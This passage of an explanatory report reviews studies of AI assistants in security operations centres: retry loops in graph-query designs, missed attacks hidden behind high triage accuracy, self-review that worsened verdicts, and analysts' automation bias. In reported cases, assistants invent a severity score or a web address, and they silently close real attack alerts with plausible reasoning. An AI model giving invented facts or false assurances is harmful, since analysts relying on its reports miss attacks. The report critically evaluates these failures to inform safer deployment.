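The reported benefit of the critique is also inconsistent. Based on the gains over all 3,300 questions, the critique design scores 9.3 points higher than the graph-only design. In the comparison by model, its lead ranges from 1.1 to 4.4 points and averages 2.5. Each model answered the same number of questions, so the two averages should be equal. The hybrid's lead over the graph-only design also differs, at 10.3 points in one analysis and 6.9 in the other.

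Despite these contradictions, the main ranking holds, because the hybrid beats the graph-only design in both analyses and with every model. The logged cases are also unaffected, since they do not depend on the judge. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the claim that the graph-only design fails on every unanswerable question should be dropped.

### Differences between models

The graph-only design's results depended heavily on which model wrote its queries. The scores and collapse rates below are for that design, and the times are average seconds per question.

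| Model | Mean score | Collapse rate | Graph-only time | Critique time | Hybrid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.55 | 4% | 38.5 | 11.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.49 | 18% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.02 | 27% | 127.5 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.18 | 36% | 15.4 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.91 | 41% | 17.4 | 6.5 | 11.7 |

Text retrieval took between 0.9 and 4.0 seconds on average. Hamzić and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 partly because it did well on coding tests, but it came third here and was by far the slowest. Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, collapsed about one-seventh as often.

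Kimi's result is further evidence that collapse on unanswerable questions is avoidable. Its 4% rate of near-zero answers means at most 29 out of 660, allowing for rounding. Even if all 29 were on unanswerable questions, Kimi would have scored above 10 on at least 21 of the 50.

The long waits also come largely from combining a retry loop with a slow model. GPT-4.1-mini used the same loop and averaged 6 seconds per question. With GPT-5.2, unanswerable questions averaged 520 seconds, so they took up about 31% of the graph-only design's total running time despite being only 8% of the questions.

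### Response time as a warning

Slow answers from the graph-only design were more likely to be bad. Answers that scored near zero took 293 seconds on average, compared with 45 seconds for the rest. Hamzić and colleagues therefore suggest a time limit, after which the software would stop and report that it has insufficient information. Their data, again from 660 questions, can be used to compare possible limits.

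| Deadline | Answers still running | Share of those that were near zero | Share of all near-zero answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 292 | 50% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 188 | 56% | 60% |
| 120 seconds | 135 | 61% | 47% |
| 300 seconds | 73 | 70% | 29% |
| 500 seconds | 48 | 77% | 21% |

A deadline of 60 seconds would have stopped about 105 near-zero answers, but also about 83 others, many of them presumably useful. A deadline of 300 seconds would have stopped only about 22 of those others while still preventing the longest waits. The better deadline depends on the work. An analyst in the middle of an incident may need to know within a minute that no answer is coming, while someone writing a weekly summary can wait.

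An assistant that stops at a deadline can still give a wrong answer. In the APT37 case, a message after 60 seconds saying there was insufficient information would have saved the analyst eleven minutes, but it would have been false because the database contained the flaw. A message that the search had run out of time would have been more accurate.

For the other designs, response time gives little warning of failure. It had almost no correlation with failure for text retrieval (−0.09) or the hybrid (−0.02). The invented severity score arrived about as fast as text retrieval's good answers. The critique design had a moderate correlation of 0.30, but its failures averaged 17.9 seconds and its successes 8.3, a difference too small for an analyst to notice reliably.

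### Whether the loop is a fundamental limitation

Hamzić and colleagues call the 39-minute search "not an implementation artifact but a fundamental limitation". They argue that a system that can only write queries for a fixed schema cannot express that something is unknown, so it keeps searching until it runs out of attempts.

An empty result can mean that the fact isn't in the database or that the query was wrong, and the software cannot determine which from the result alone. In the GoAnywhere case the fact was missing, so the search should have ended at the first empty result. Stopping there in the APT37 case would have lost a correct answer, because the query was wrong. Kabra and colleagues found a related problem in a different graph system, where one search mode returned almost nothing for short reports and gave no error.

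But the software usually has more information. Neo4j, the database in the study, issues a warning when a query names a property that does not exist anywhere in the database, according to Neo4j's *List of notification codes*. If "affected_version" appeared nowhere, the software could have detected that on the first attempt. The warning alone is not enough, because it includes advice to check the spelling, and a model that follows this advice might just try another name. The designer has to add a rule, such as stopping if the schema contains no property similar to the one requested.

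Retrying after an empty result was also a design choice. Hamzić and colleagues say they followed a reference design from LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. They probably mean the one in *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database*. In that design, when a valid query finds nothing, the software stops searching and sends the model a message that it couldn't find any relevant information. LangChain explains that a blank result can lead a model to invent an answer.

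The LangChain design has a similar gap in its correction step. Before running a query, it checks for properties that are missing from the schema and sends any faulty query back for correction. The correction prompt tells the model to reply only with a query, so the model cannot report that the property doesn't exist. A question like the GoAnywhere one could still cause repeated failed corrections, but allowing one other reply, such as "not in the schema", would let the model end the loop.

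The study's own results also count against the claim. The graph-only design correctly refused 44% of unanswerable questions, so it could evidently express that something was unknown. Hamzić and colleagues recommend limits on retries and explicit rules for abstaining, which would help little if the problem were fundamental. The ambiguity of an empty result is hard to remove, but a system that spends 39 minutes on one has a flaw in the software around the model.

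A limit on attempts is a poor substitute for a deadline, because the time per attempt varies so much. Twenty-five attempts would take 39 minutes at GPT-5.2's pace in the GoAnywhere case, but less than a minute at 2 seconds each. Framework defaults offer little protection either. In August 2025, LangChain's *Graph API* gave a default limit of 25 steps for LangGraph, which Hamzić and colleagues used to build their loop. Their cap on attempts is also 25, though they don't say whether one came from the other. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says that programs often reach the limit because of an infinite loop.

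The current version of LangChain's *Graph API* gives a default limit of 10,007 steps. If each attempt took two steps and 94 seconds, a loop like the GoAnywhere one would run for more than five days before the software stopped it. A SOC using such a framework should set its own deadline in seconds and have the software report a timeout instead of returning an empty answer.

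## Missed attacks behind high accuracy in alert triage

When an assistant closes an alert about a real attack, the analyst gets no sign of the error, whereas an empty answer after 39 minutes at least shows that the search failed. The missed attack may also barely affect the assistant's accuracy.

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI systems on ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack and 1,022 were harmless. Closing every alert unread would give an accuracy of 82.0%, and one of the systems scored slightly lower.

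### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this kind of arithmetic to security software. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million, or 0.002%. The share of alarms that are real is then:

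p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × α)

Suppose about 2 in 100,000 records come from attacks. Even if every attack record sets off an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless records means that only about 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000. Axelsson expected staff to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software.

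He also pointed out that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector is. On his imagined site, a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 99.998% of records. For the same reason, a buyer learns little from a claim that 99.99% of the alerts an assistant closed were harmless. If 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, a SOC would get that figure by closing every alert unread.

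### Five ways to organise an investigation

ALERT-BENCH uses four days of recorded network and machine logs that include a staged attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and its rules raised the alerts. The assistant receives one alert at a time and decides what else to look for. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, count events over a period, or look for unusual patterns. It then closes or escalates the alert.

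Tsegai and colleagues tried five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, choosing each one after reading the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
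- CoVe (Chain-of-Verification) writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and revises it.

The counts below follow from the rates they published.

| Design | Missed attack alerts (of 225) | Needless escalations (of 1,022) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 225 (100%) | 0 | 82.0% |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 81.8% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 85.6% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 89.5% |
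| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 90.0% |
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 92.6% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. CoVe used more than six times as much text per alert and got two fewer alerts right than the rule that closes everything. Self-Consistency was more accurate than ReAct even though it missed six more attack alerts, because it made 12 fewer needless escalations.

Direct-Prompt closed four in ten attack alerts but still reached 92.6% accuracy because it was right about 1,021 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

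### Empty searches read as evidence of safety

The designs were far more likely to close an attack alert when none of their searches returned a record. In those cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts. ReAct closed 98.6%, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The fifth, Direct-Prompt, closed 80.0%, compared with 27.6%.

An empty result shows only that nothing matched that search. In a later test, an assistant investigated an alert triggered by an attacker guessing folder names on a web server. It searched for the exact web address in the alert, which the attacker had tried only once. The search found only the original alert, so the assistant closed the alert. A search for other requests from the same sender would probably have revealed the scan.

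Closing an alert after empty searches was no more reliable than closing one at random. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations ended in closure without retrieving any records. Of those closures, 937 were correct and 211 were missed attacks, so 81.6% of the closed alerts were harmless, compared with 82.0% of all alerts in the sample.

More searching did not solve the problem of missed attacks. The published percentages imply that Direct-Prompt and ReAct each missed 47 attack alerts when they had retrieved records, and that Direct-Prompt missed 44 and ReAct 69 when they had retrieved none. The whole difference comes from investigations that retrieved no records, and ReAct had more of those investigations.

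The correlation between empty searches and missed attacks may partly have another cause. An isolated event leaves few other traces, so it can produce empty searches and also be hard to recognise as an attack. Empty searches also can't explain all 602 misses, because in 391 of them the assistant had retrieved at least one record.

The graph-only design for threat intelligence made the opposite mistake, treating every empty result as a failed query.

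### Self-review made verdicts worse

Self-Refine and CoVe both review their first verdict. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Without the review step, both would have been more than 90% accurate.

Most of Self-Refine's changes turned closures into escalations, which raised its needless escalations from 8 to 65. About half of CoVe's changes turned escalations into closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67, which is much worse for a SOC than extra escalations.

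Self-Refine retrieved no new records before 74 of its 95 changes. It only reinterpreted the records it already had, so there was little reason to expect the new verdicts to be better.

Four of the five designs retrieved fewer useful results before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the investigation.

### The redesigned system

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work between three model roles and one piece of ordinary software:

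1. The Strategist decides what to search for, and the software, called the Executor, runs up to five searches. The Executor records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if something important is missing.
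4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection. It closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either a harmless explanation that the evidence supports or an investigation thorough enough to justify closure, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

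One harmless alert concerned an employee's mail account that had logged in seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist called it an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and that a mail program might be reconnecting, and the Judge closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and made 12 needless escalations. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the earlier designs did, but a perfect system would have sent 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks. AIDA took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest earlier design.

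The independent challenge is the most distinctive part of AIDA, but it doesn't explain the fall in missed attacks. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it changed a needless escalation to a correct closure, so it never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist had marked for closure. It also never triggered a second round of searches when running on GPT-4.1.

A smaller test of 300 alerts, including 54 from attacks, points the same way:

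| Roles used | Missed attack alerts | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth as much text. The extra roles mainly reduced needless escalations.

Much of the reduction in missed attacks may come from the Strategist's instructions. They state that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless event, that the model should try other searches when the first ones find little, and that a lack of related events does not make an alert harmless. The study doesn't test Direct-Prompt with the same instructions, so it doesn't show how much they achieve without the rest of the design.

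### How accuracy hides the improvement

The accuracy of the best earlier design and of AIDA follows from the number of attack alerts each caught and the number of harmless alerts each closed:

Direct-Prompt: (134 + 1,021) / 1,247 = 92.6%

AIDA: (218 + 1,010) / 1,247 = 98.5%

With AIDA, accuracy rises by 5.9 percentage points and missed attack alerts fall from 91 to 7. A buyer who judged performance by accuracy alone might consider AIDA a modest improvement at seven times the price.

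If attacks were rarer, the worse detector would have the higher accuracy. If 2% of alerts came from attacks and both systems kept their error rates, Direct-Prompt would be 99.1% accurate and AIDA 98.8%, although Direct-Prompt would still miss 40.4% of attack alerts. AIDA would be more accurate once attacks made up more than about 2.8% of alerts. That threshold is rough because Direct-Prompt made only one needless escalation, too few to establish a rate.

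Choosing a model by accuracy can also lead a SOC to pick one that misses more attacks. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with several open-weight models on the 300-alert subset. AIDA was 91.3% accurate with GPT-OSS 120B, missing 21 of the 54 attack alerts (39%) and making 5 needless escalations. It was 89.7% accurate with Gemma4 31B, missing no attack alerts but making 31 needless escalations.

The same thing happens if a SOC combines the five earlier designs and escalates an alert whenever any of them does. Missed attack alerts fall from 91 with Direct-Prompt to 26, but needless escalations rise to 143 and accuracy drops to 86.4%. The combination misses an attack only when all five designs miss it, which would have happened only about 9 times if their misses were independent. The higher actual count is further evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together.

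### Almost all the attack alerts came from two scans

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from folder guessing and 94 from a scan for flaws in WordPress, software that runs websites. Only 3 came from a scan for network services and 2 from an intruder gaining higher privileges. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about noisy scouting but almost none about the later stages of an intrusion, when a missed alert can do the most harm.

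The redesign brought no improvement on those five rarer alerts, since Direct-Prompt and AIDA each caught only one. AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts and one of the two privilege-escalation alerts. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but AIDA's 3.1% clearly reflects its performance on the two web scans and is not evidence that it reliably catches privilege escalation.

The web scans in the sample are also unusually easy to separate from harmless activity. Two Wazuh rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. A script without AI that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts, made no needless escalations and reached 99.6% accuracy, better than AIDA on all three measures.

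Nobody could have written that script with confidence before seeing the labels, and harmless visitors to a real website cause errors too. But the test never required an assistant to tell malicious web errors from innocent ones. The five earlier designs look worse because they missed many alerts that a simple rule could catch.

Some of AIDA's remaining misses may have been unavoidable. Three of the seven alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number.

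Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which could have given it an advantage on this attack. They then ran it unchanged on a second set of logs with 337 alerts, 20 of them (5.9%) from an attack that included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and made 2 needless escalations. This is encouraging, but with so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Both sets of logs also come from the same collection of simulated attacks.

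### Models that are too suspicious

In other tests, models make the opposite error. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs from 51 attacks and harmless situations. Some logs came from their own lab and the rest from a public dataset by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The software split long logs into pieces, and each model judged each piece separately.

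On the triage task with the DARPA logs, every model caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 flagged 8% of the 145 harmless pieces of the logs as attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. An attack counted as caught if the model flagged any of its pieces, and each attack had three to seven. A program that flagged 80% of pieces at random would have about a 99% chance of catching all five attacks, so Gemini's perfect recall does not show that it could recognise an attack.

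Models often raised these false alarms because of suspicious-sounding names. Several treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence of an attack, although DARPA had labelled the activity harmless. A SOC that knew the task would have dismissed the alarm immediately.

The same models did badly at finding lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one machine to reach others. In the DARPA logs, they found between 1 and 7 of 19 cases. GPT-5 found one and wrongly flagged 3 of about 61,000 log lines. Its accuracy by line would be 99.97%, even though it missed the other 18 cases.

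Three of the researchers work at Google, and one of them also worked on ALERT-BENCH. Google's models raised the most false alarms on this triage task, so the results show little sign of favouritism. Anand and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because changing the prompt improved some models and made others worse.

### Tests that start from a known attack

In many investigation benchmarks, the assistant is told, directly or indirectly, that an attack has happened, so these benchmarks don't test whether it would close a real attack as harmless.

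*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark built at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. Its main part has 229 questions about 25 security incidents, all of them real attacks within the exercises. The best of the 11 models tested answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of questions correctly in easy incidents involving computer memory, but only 33% in hard ones. An average over all questions would hide both the gap between easy and hard incidents and the number of incomplete investigations.

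SIABench also has a triage part with 80 false alarms and 55 real attacks. Closing every alert would be right only 59% of the time, so accuracy is harder to inflate than in ALERT-BENCH. However, each alert comes with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the assistant has to interpret the traffic but doesn't have to find it in a whole company's logs, where a badly chosen search could return nothing.

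Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), who work at Legion Security, gave agents a harder search in *LEGION*, with 74 types of attack hidden in the logs of simulated companies. The agents found 82–88% of the indicators they should have reported, such as the attacker's addresses, but 28–39% of the indicators they did report were unrelated to the attack. When the researchers tripled the number of events at one company, the share of correct indicators fell only from 69% to 65%. Every case contains an attack, so these figures can't show how often an agent would wrongly close a case.

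The competition questions used by Kassianik and colleagues give the agent even more guidance. For 23 of the 31, it also received findings from earlier parts of the investigation. This makes the task closer to following up a known incident than to discovering one.

### Searching without an alert

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert or guiding questions, and asked them to find the exact times of malicious events. The researchers combined recordings of 106 attack procedures into 26 simulated campaigns for the test.

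Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged an average of 3.8% of malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. No model passed. Opus reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. Setting a pass mark for each tactic is like a security operations center setting separate limits on different kinds of failure.

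This task is harder than triage, where an alert gives the assistant a starting point. An analyst can discover an intrusion without finding every malicious record, so finding 3.8% of events does not mean missing 96.2% of attacks.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Ambuj Kumar, one of the three, heads Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work. In its press release about the benchmark, Simbian argues that to do well, models need additional software around them, which the company sells.

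The press release gives a very different figure for the same model, saying that Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but the averaging method could also explain much of the gap. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 scanning events and 10 password-theft events, and a model finds 20 of the first and 8 of the second. It has found 2.8% of all events, but an average of 41% per tactic. A SOC would want results for each tactic, because either average could hide a tactic that the model misses completely.

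Simbian also says its own product achieves "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments". The press release doesn't give the share of alerts that were real attacks or the share of attacks the product missed, so a buyer can't tell whether it works better than dismissing every alert unread.

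## Whether analysts notice the failures in time

An assistant's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it or lets it stand. If analysts caught nearly every wrong answer, an invented severity score would mean a minute of checking instead of an unpatched server, and a SOC could judge assistants by their average performance. If analysts catch few, the SOC will suffer failures at close to the rates measured in testing. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, those rates reached 40% or more of attack alerts for every standard design.

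### What analysts ask for

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically asking what a command did. Another 22% asked the model to write or edit text, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and these came from seven analysts.

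Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to make the decision themselves. The tool's limits may also explain the result, because the model could not access the internet or the company's systems and so could not investigate anything.

The 4% figure also understates how often a wrong answer could do harm. If the model explains a command but leaves out that it switches off logging, an analyst might decide to close the alert based on bad information. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often the explanations were wrong or how often analysts noticed the errors.

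Newer assistants give a verdict even when no one asks for one. The SOC AI Companion, the university SOC's agent, ends every draft report with an assessment and a recommendation.

### What practitioners fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated five risks of using language models, and in almost every interview they rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. SOC staff used to complain mostly about false alarms, but the security chief of one large company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

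One SOC manager said that when the assistant works well, people could skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to that. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue and explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong.

The practitioners' concerns are mostly predictions. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output, but Thurner and colleagues had no record of attacks missed as a result. The researchers also supplied the list of risks, which may have made over-reliance more prominent. Although the interviews are good evidence that practitioners are worried, they are of little use for estimating how many bad answers practitioners miss.

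### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people both to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Few experiments have tested whether security analysts notice an AI assistant's failures in time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there are few studies of how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. The best evidence comes from Bono's phishing trial, which used professionals and planted errors.

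To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and replaced its explanation with one written for a harmless email. A fake message from Microsoft 365, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one such error and one harmless email that the agent wrongly labeled malicious.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent who got it wrong | Analysts without it who got it wrong |
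|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |

A false "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss the attack. About 26 of 56 people with the agent missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 without it. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. A false "malicious" verdict made little difference, and Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting those verdicts without checking them. Even so, analysts failed to correct more than half of these false alarms.

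The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. Bono told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. Bono also paid them partly for speed. They used some judgement, overruling 54% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts but only 14% of the correct ones.

Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent first saw the five emails it had flagged and saw the planted miss later, while the control group saw the emails in random order. A third group saw the agent's order without its verdicts, which could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report how often that group overlooked the planted miss.

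Studies of non-professionals also find that people follow wrong advice, though not always. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people classify emails and 24 people with computing backgrounds classify network traffic. Participants had help from a language model either at first or later. The counts below cover both tasks.

| | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
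| Changed a wrong answer after correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a correct answer after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The advice helped more often than it hurt. Participants' recall on network traffic rose from 59% to 75% with the advice, but everyone did that task alone first, so practice may account for some of the gain. In the email task, confident wording made the odds that a participant would follow the advice nearly five times as high. Invented answers often sound certain, so analysts may be prone to following them too.

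In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people who were not security professionals set up a laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two, such as to choose a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. One followed firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Participants had no internet access, so unlike an analyst, they couldn't check the advice elsewhere.

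In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% cannot be compared directly with Bono's 46% to show that these experts were more resistant to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while Bono's figure covers only cases where the agent was wrong.

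### Reviewing drafts in a working SOC

Experiments show how people respond to planted errors, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares the SOC AI Companion's drafts for real tickets with the reports that analysts filed. Six analysts used the tool on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. Their managers had picked experienced people because they were less likely to miss mistakes.

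The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%, so they did not simply accept whatever it produced. But nearly all their changes went in one direction:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as malicious | Closed as uncertain | Closed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

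Analysts relied on local knowledge for many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as harmless, 15 concerned a tunnelling service that students often use on their own devices.

Analysts never overturned the Companion's verdict that a ticket was harmless. Nobody investigated those 38 tickets independently, so the Companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have missed its mistakes. This fits Bono's finding that analysts with the agent were less diligent than the control group about emails the agent had judged harmless, but just as diligent about those it had judged malicious.

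On one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst found this out only by asking where the address came from. Analysts rarely asked such questions; they sent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets and asked for raw evidence six times.

Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by having the software attach screenshots of each page it looked up. The language model couldn't produce images, so analysts could trust that a screenshot came from the source. After this change, analysts used the Companion far more and kept at least some screenshots on 90% of tickets. Screenshots are a good defence against invented facts but little help against a missed attack, because a genuine screenshot of an empty search does not show which search the assistant should have run.

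### How visible each failure is

The kinds of failure differ in how much they give an analyst to notice. The table runs from the most visible to the least.

| Failure | What the analyst sees | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout during an incident | No answer | The wait itself |
| Crash or invalid tool call | An error | The error message |
| False "malicious" verdict | A request to act | Checking the evidence first |
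| Invented fact | An ordinary answer | Asking for its source |
| False "harmless" verdict in a draft | An ordinary report | Investigating again |
| Attack alert that the assistant closes itself | Nothing | Another alert, or the damage |

By this measure, the 39-minute search was one of the less dangerous failures in the test by Hamzić and colleagues, because an analyst would have given up on it long before the end. The invented severity score was more dangerous because it arrived almost at once and looked like any other score.

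However, people notice a long delay only if they are waiting for the result. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a system that retried a failed step all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. They studied 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search and other tools. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to discover, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

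In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new model for measuring similarity, but the software still processed users' questions with the old one. The search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. A threat-intelligence assistant that fetches reports this way could fail similarly, and its users might not know enough about an unfamiliar attacker to complain.

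These incidents come from many kinds of software, not specifically from SOCs. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so the true average delay is probably longer than 4.2 days.

Silent failures happen in security software too. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* is a practitioner's account of a system that triages alerts and posts its verdicts in a chat room. When the computer running the main language model failed, the software switched to a backup model as intended. The backup returned empty verdicts, which the software took to mean there was nothing to report, so it kept processing alerts without posting anything or raising an error.

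The practitioner found out only when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day, after it had posted nothing for most of an hour. The silence was noticeable because people expected regular messages in the chat room. If the backup had called every alert harmless, with a plausible reason, the room would have looked normal. The practitioner now sends a test alert through the system on a schedule and gets a warning if no verdict appears within a few minutes.

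### What review recovers and what it costs

Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent has judged harmless, because they usually agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. That would make sense if the agent almost never missed an attack, but its recall is about 80%, so it misses about one in five.

At that level, the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails. Bono's results imply that analysts who review everything would recover about 11 of those 20 but would also wrongly dismiss about 10 of the 80 that the agent catches. Full review would therefore miss 19 attacks, compared with 30 if the agent closes the emails it judges harmless without review. Unaided analysts missed 21, so full review with the agent is about as safe as working without it, while closing emails automatically saves time but misses more attacks.

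Review takes a lot of time, though. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It closes 880 emails, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts using the agent took about 1.8 minutes per harmless email. (Bono's table gives the unit as seconds, but nobody could read emails that fast.) Reading all 880 would take about 26 hours, catch 13 of the 24 malicious emails and raise about 120 false alarms. That is about two hours of reading and nine false alarms for each malicious email caught.

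The three analysts who used the Companion most had median times of 8 to 21 minutes per full ticket, including the assistant's running time and any interruptions. They estimated that it saved roughly 30–50% of their time, but nobody timed comparable tickets without it. If analysts repeated each investigation to check for missed attacks, most of that saving would disappear.

The experiment also suggests that the limit on missed attacks should be stricter. The earlier example allowed an assistant to miss attacks on 0.05% of alerts, assuming reviewers would catch 80% of the misses. If reviewers catch only 54%, as in Bono's trial, the limit falls to about 0.02%. Assistant C misses attacks on 0.04% of alerts, so it would exceed the limit even though an analyst reads every closed alert.

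Once the assistant closes alerts by itself, analysts review only the alerts it escalates. They can remove false alarms but cannot recover attacks the assistant missed, and they can wrongly dismiss attacks it caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this with analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. As they review more of the alerts, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

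Automatic closure therefore removes the only routine check on attacks the assistant misses, although that check caught only about half of them in Bono's trial. Analysts may still discover an attack if it triggers another alert that the assistant escalates. If the assistant misjudges both alerts for the same reason, analysts may not learn of the attack until it has done damage.

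## Whether better models and system designs remove the failures

If analysts catch only about half of the attacks an assistant misses, the SOC needs an assistant that misses fewer. Developers release better models every few months and keep adding safeguards, so severe failures might disappear along with ordinary errors.

Suppose last year's assistant made errors on 10% of alerts, including severe failures on 1%, and this year's makes errors on 5%. If severe failures have also halved, the SOC would choose the same assistant whether it judged by average performance or by severe failures, and the dispute over averages would matter little. If severe failures are still at 1%, one error in five is now severe instead of one in ten, and the lower overall error rate doesn't show this.

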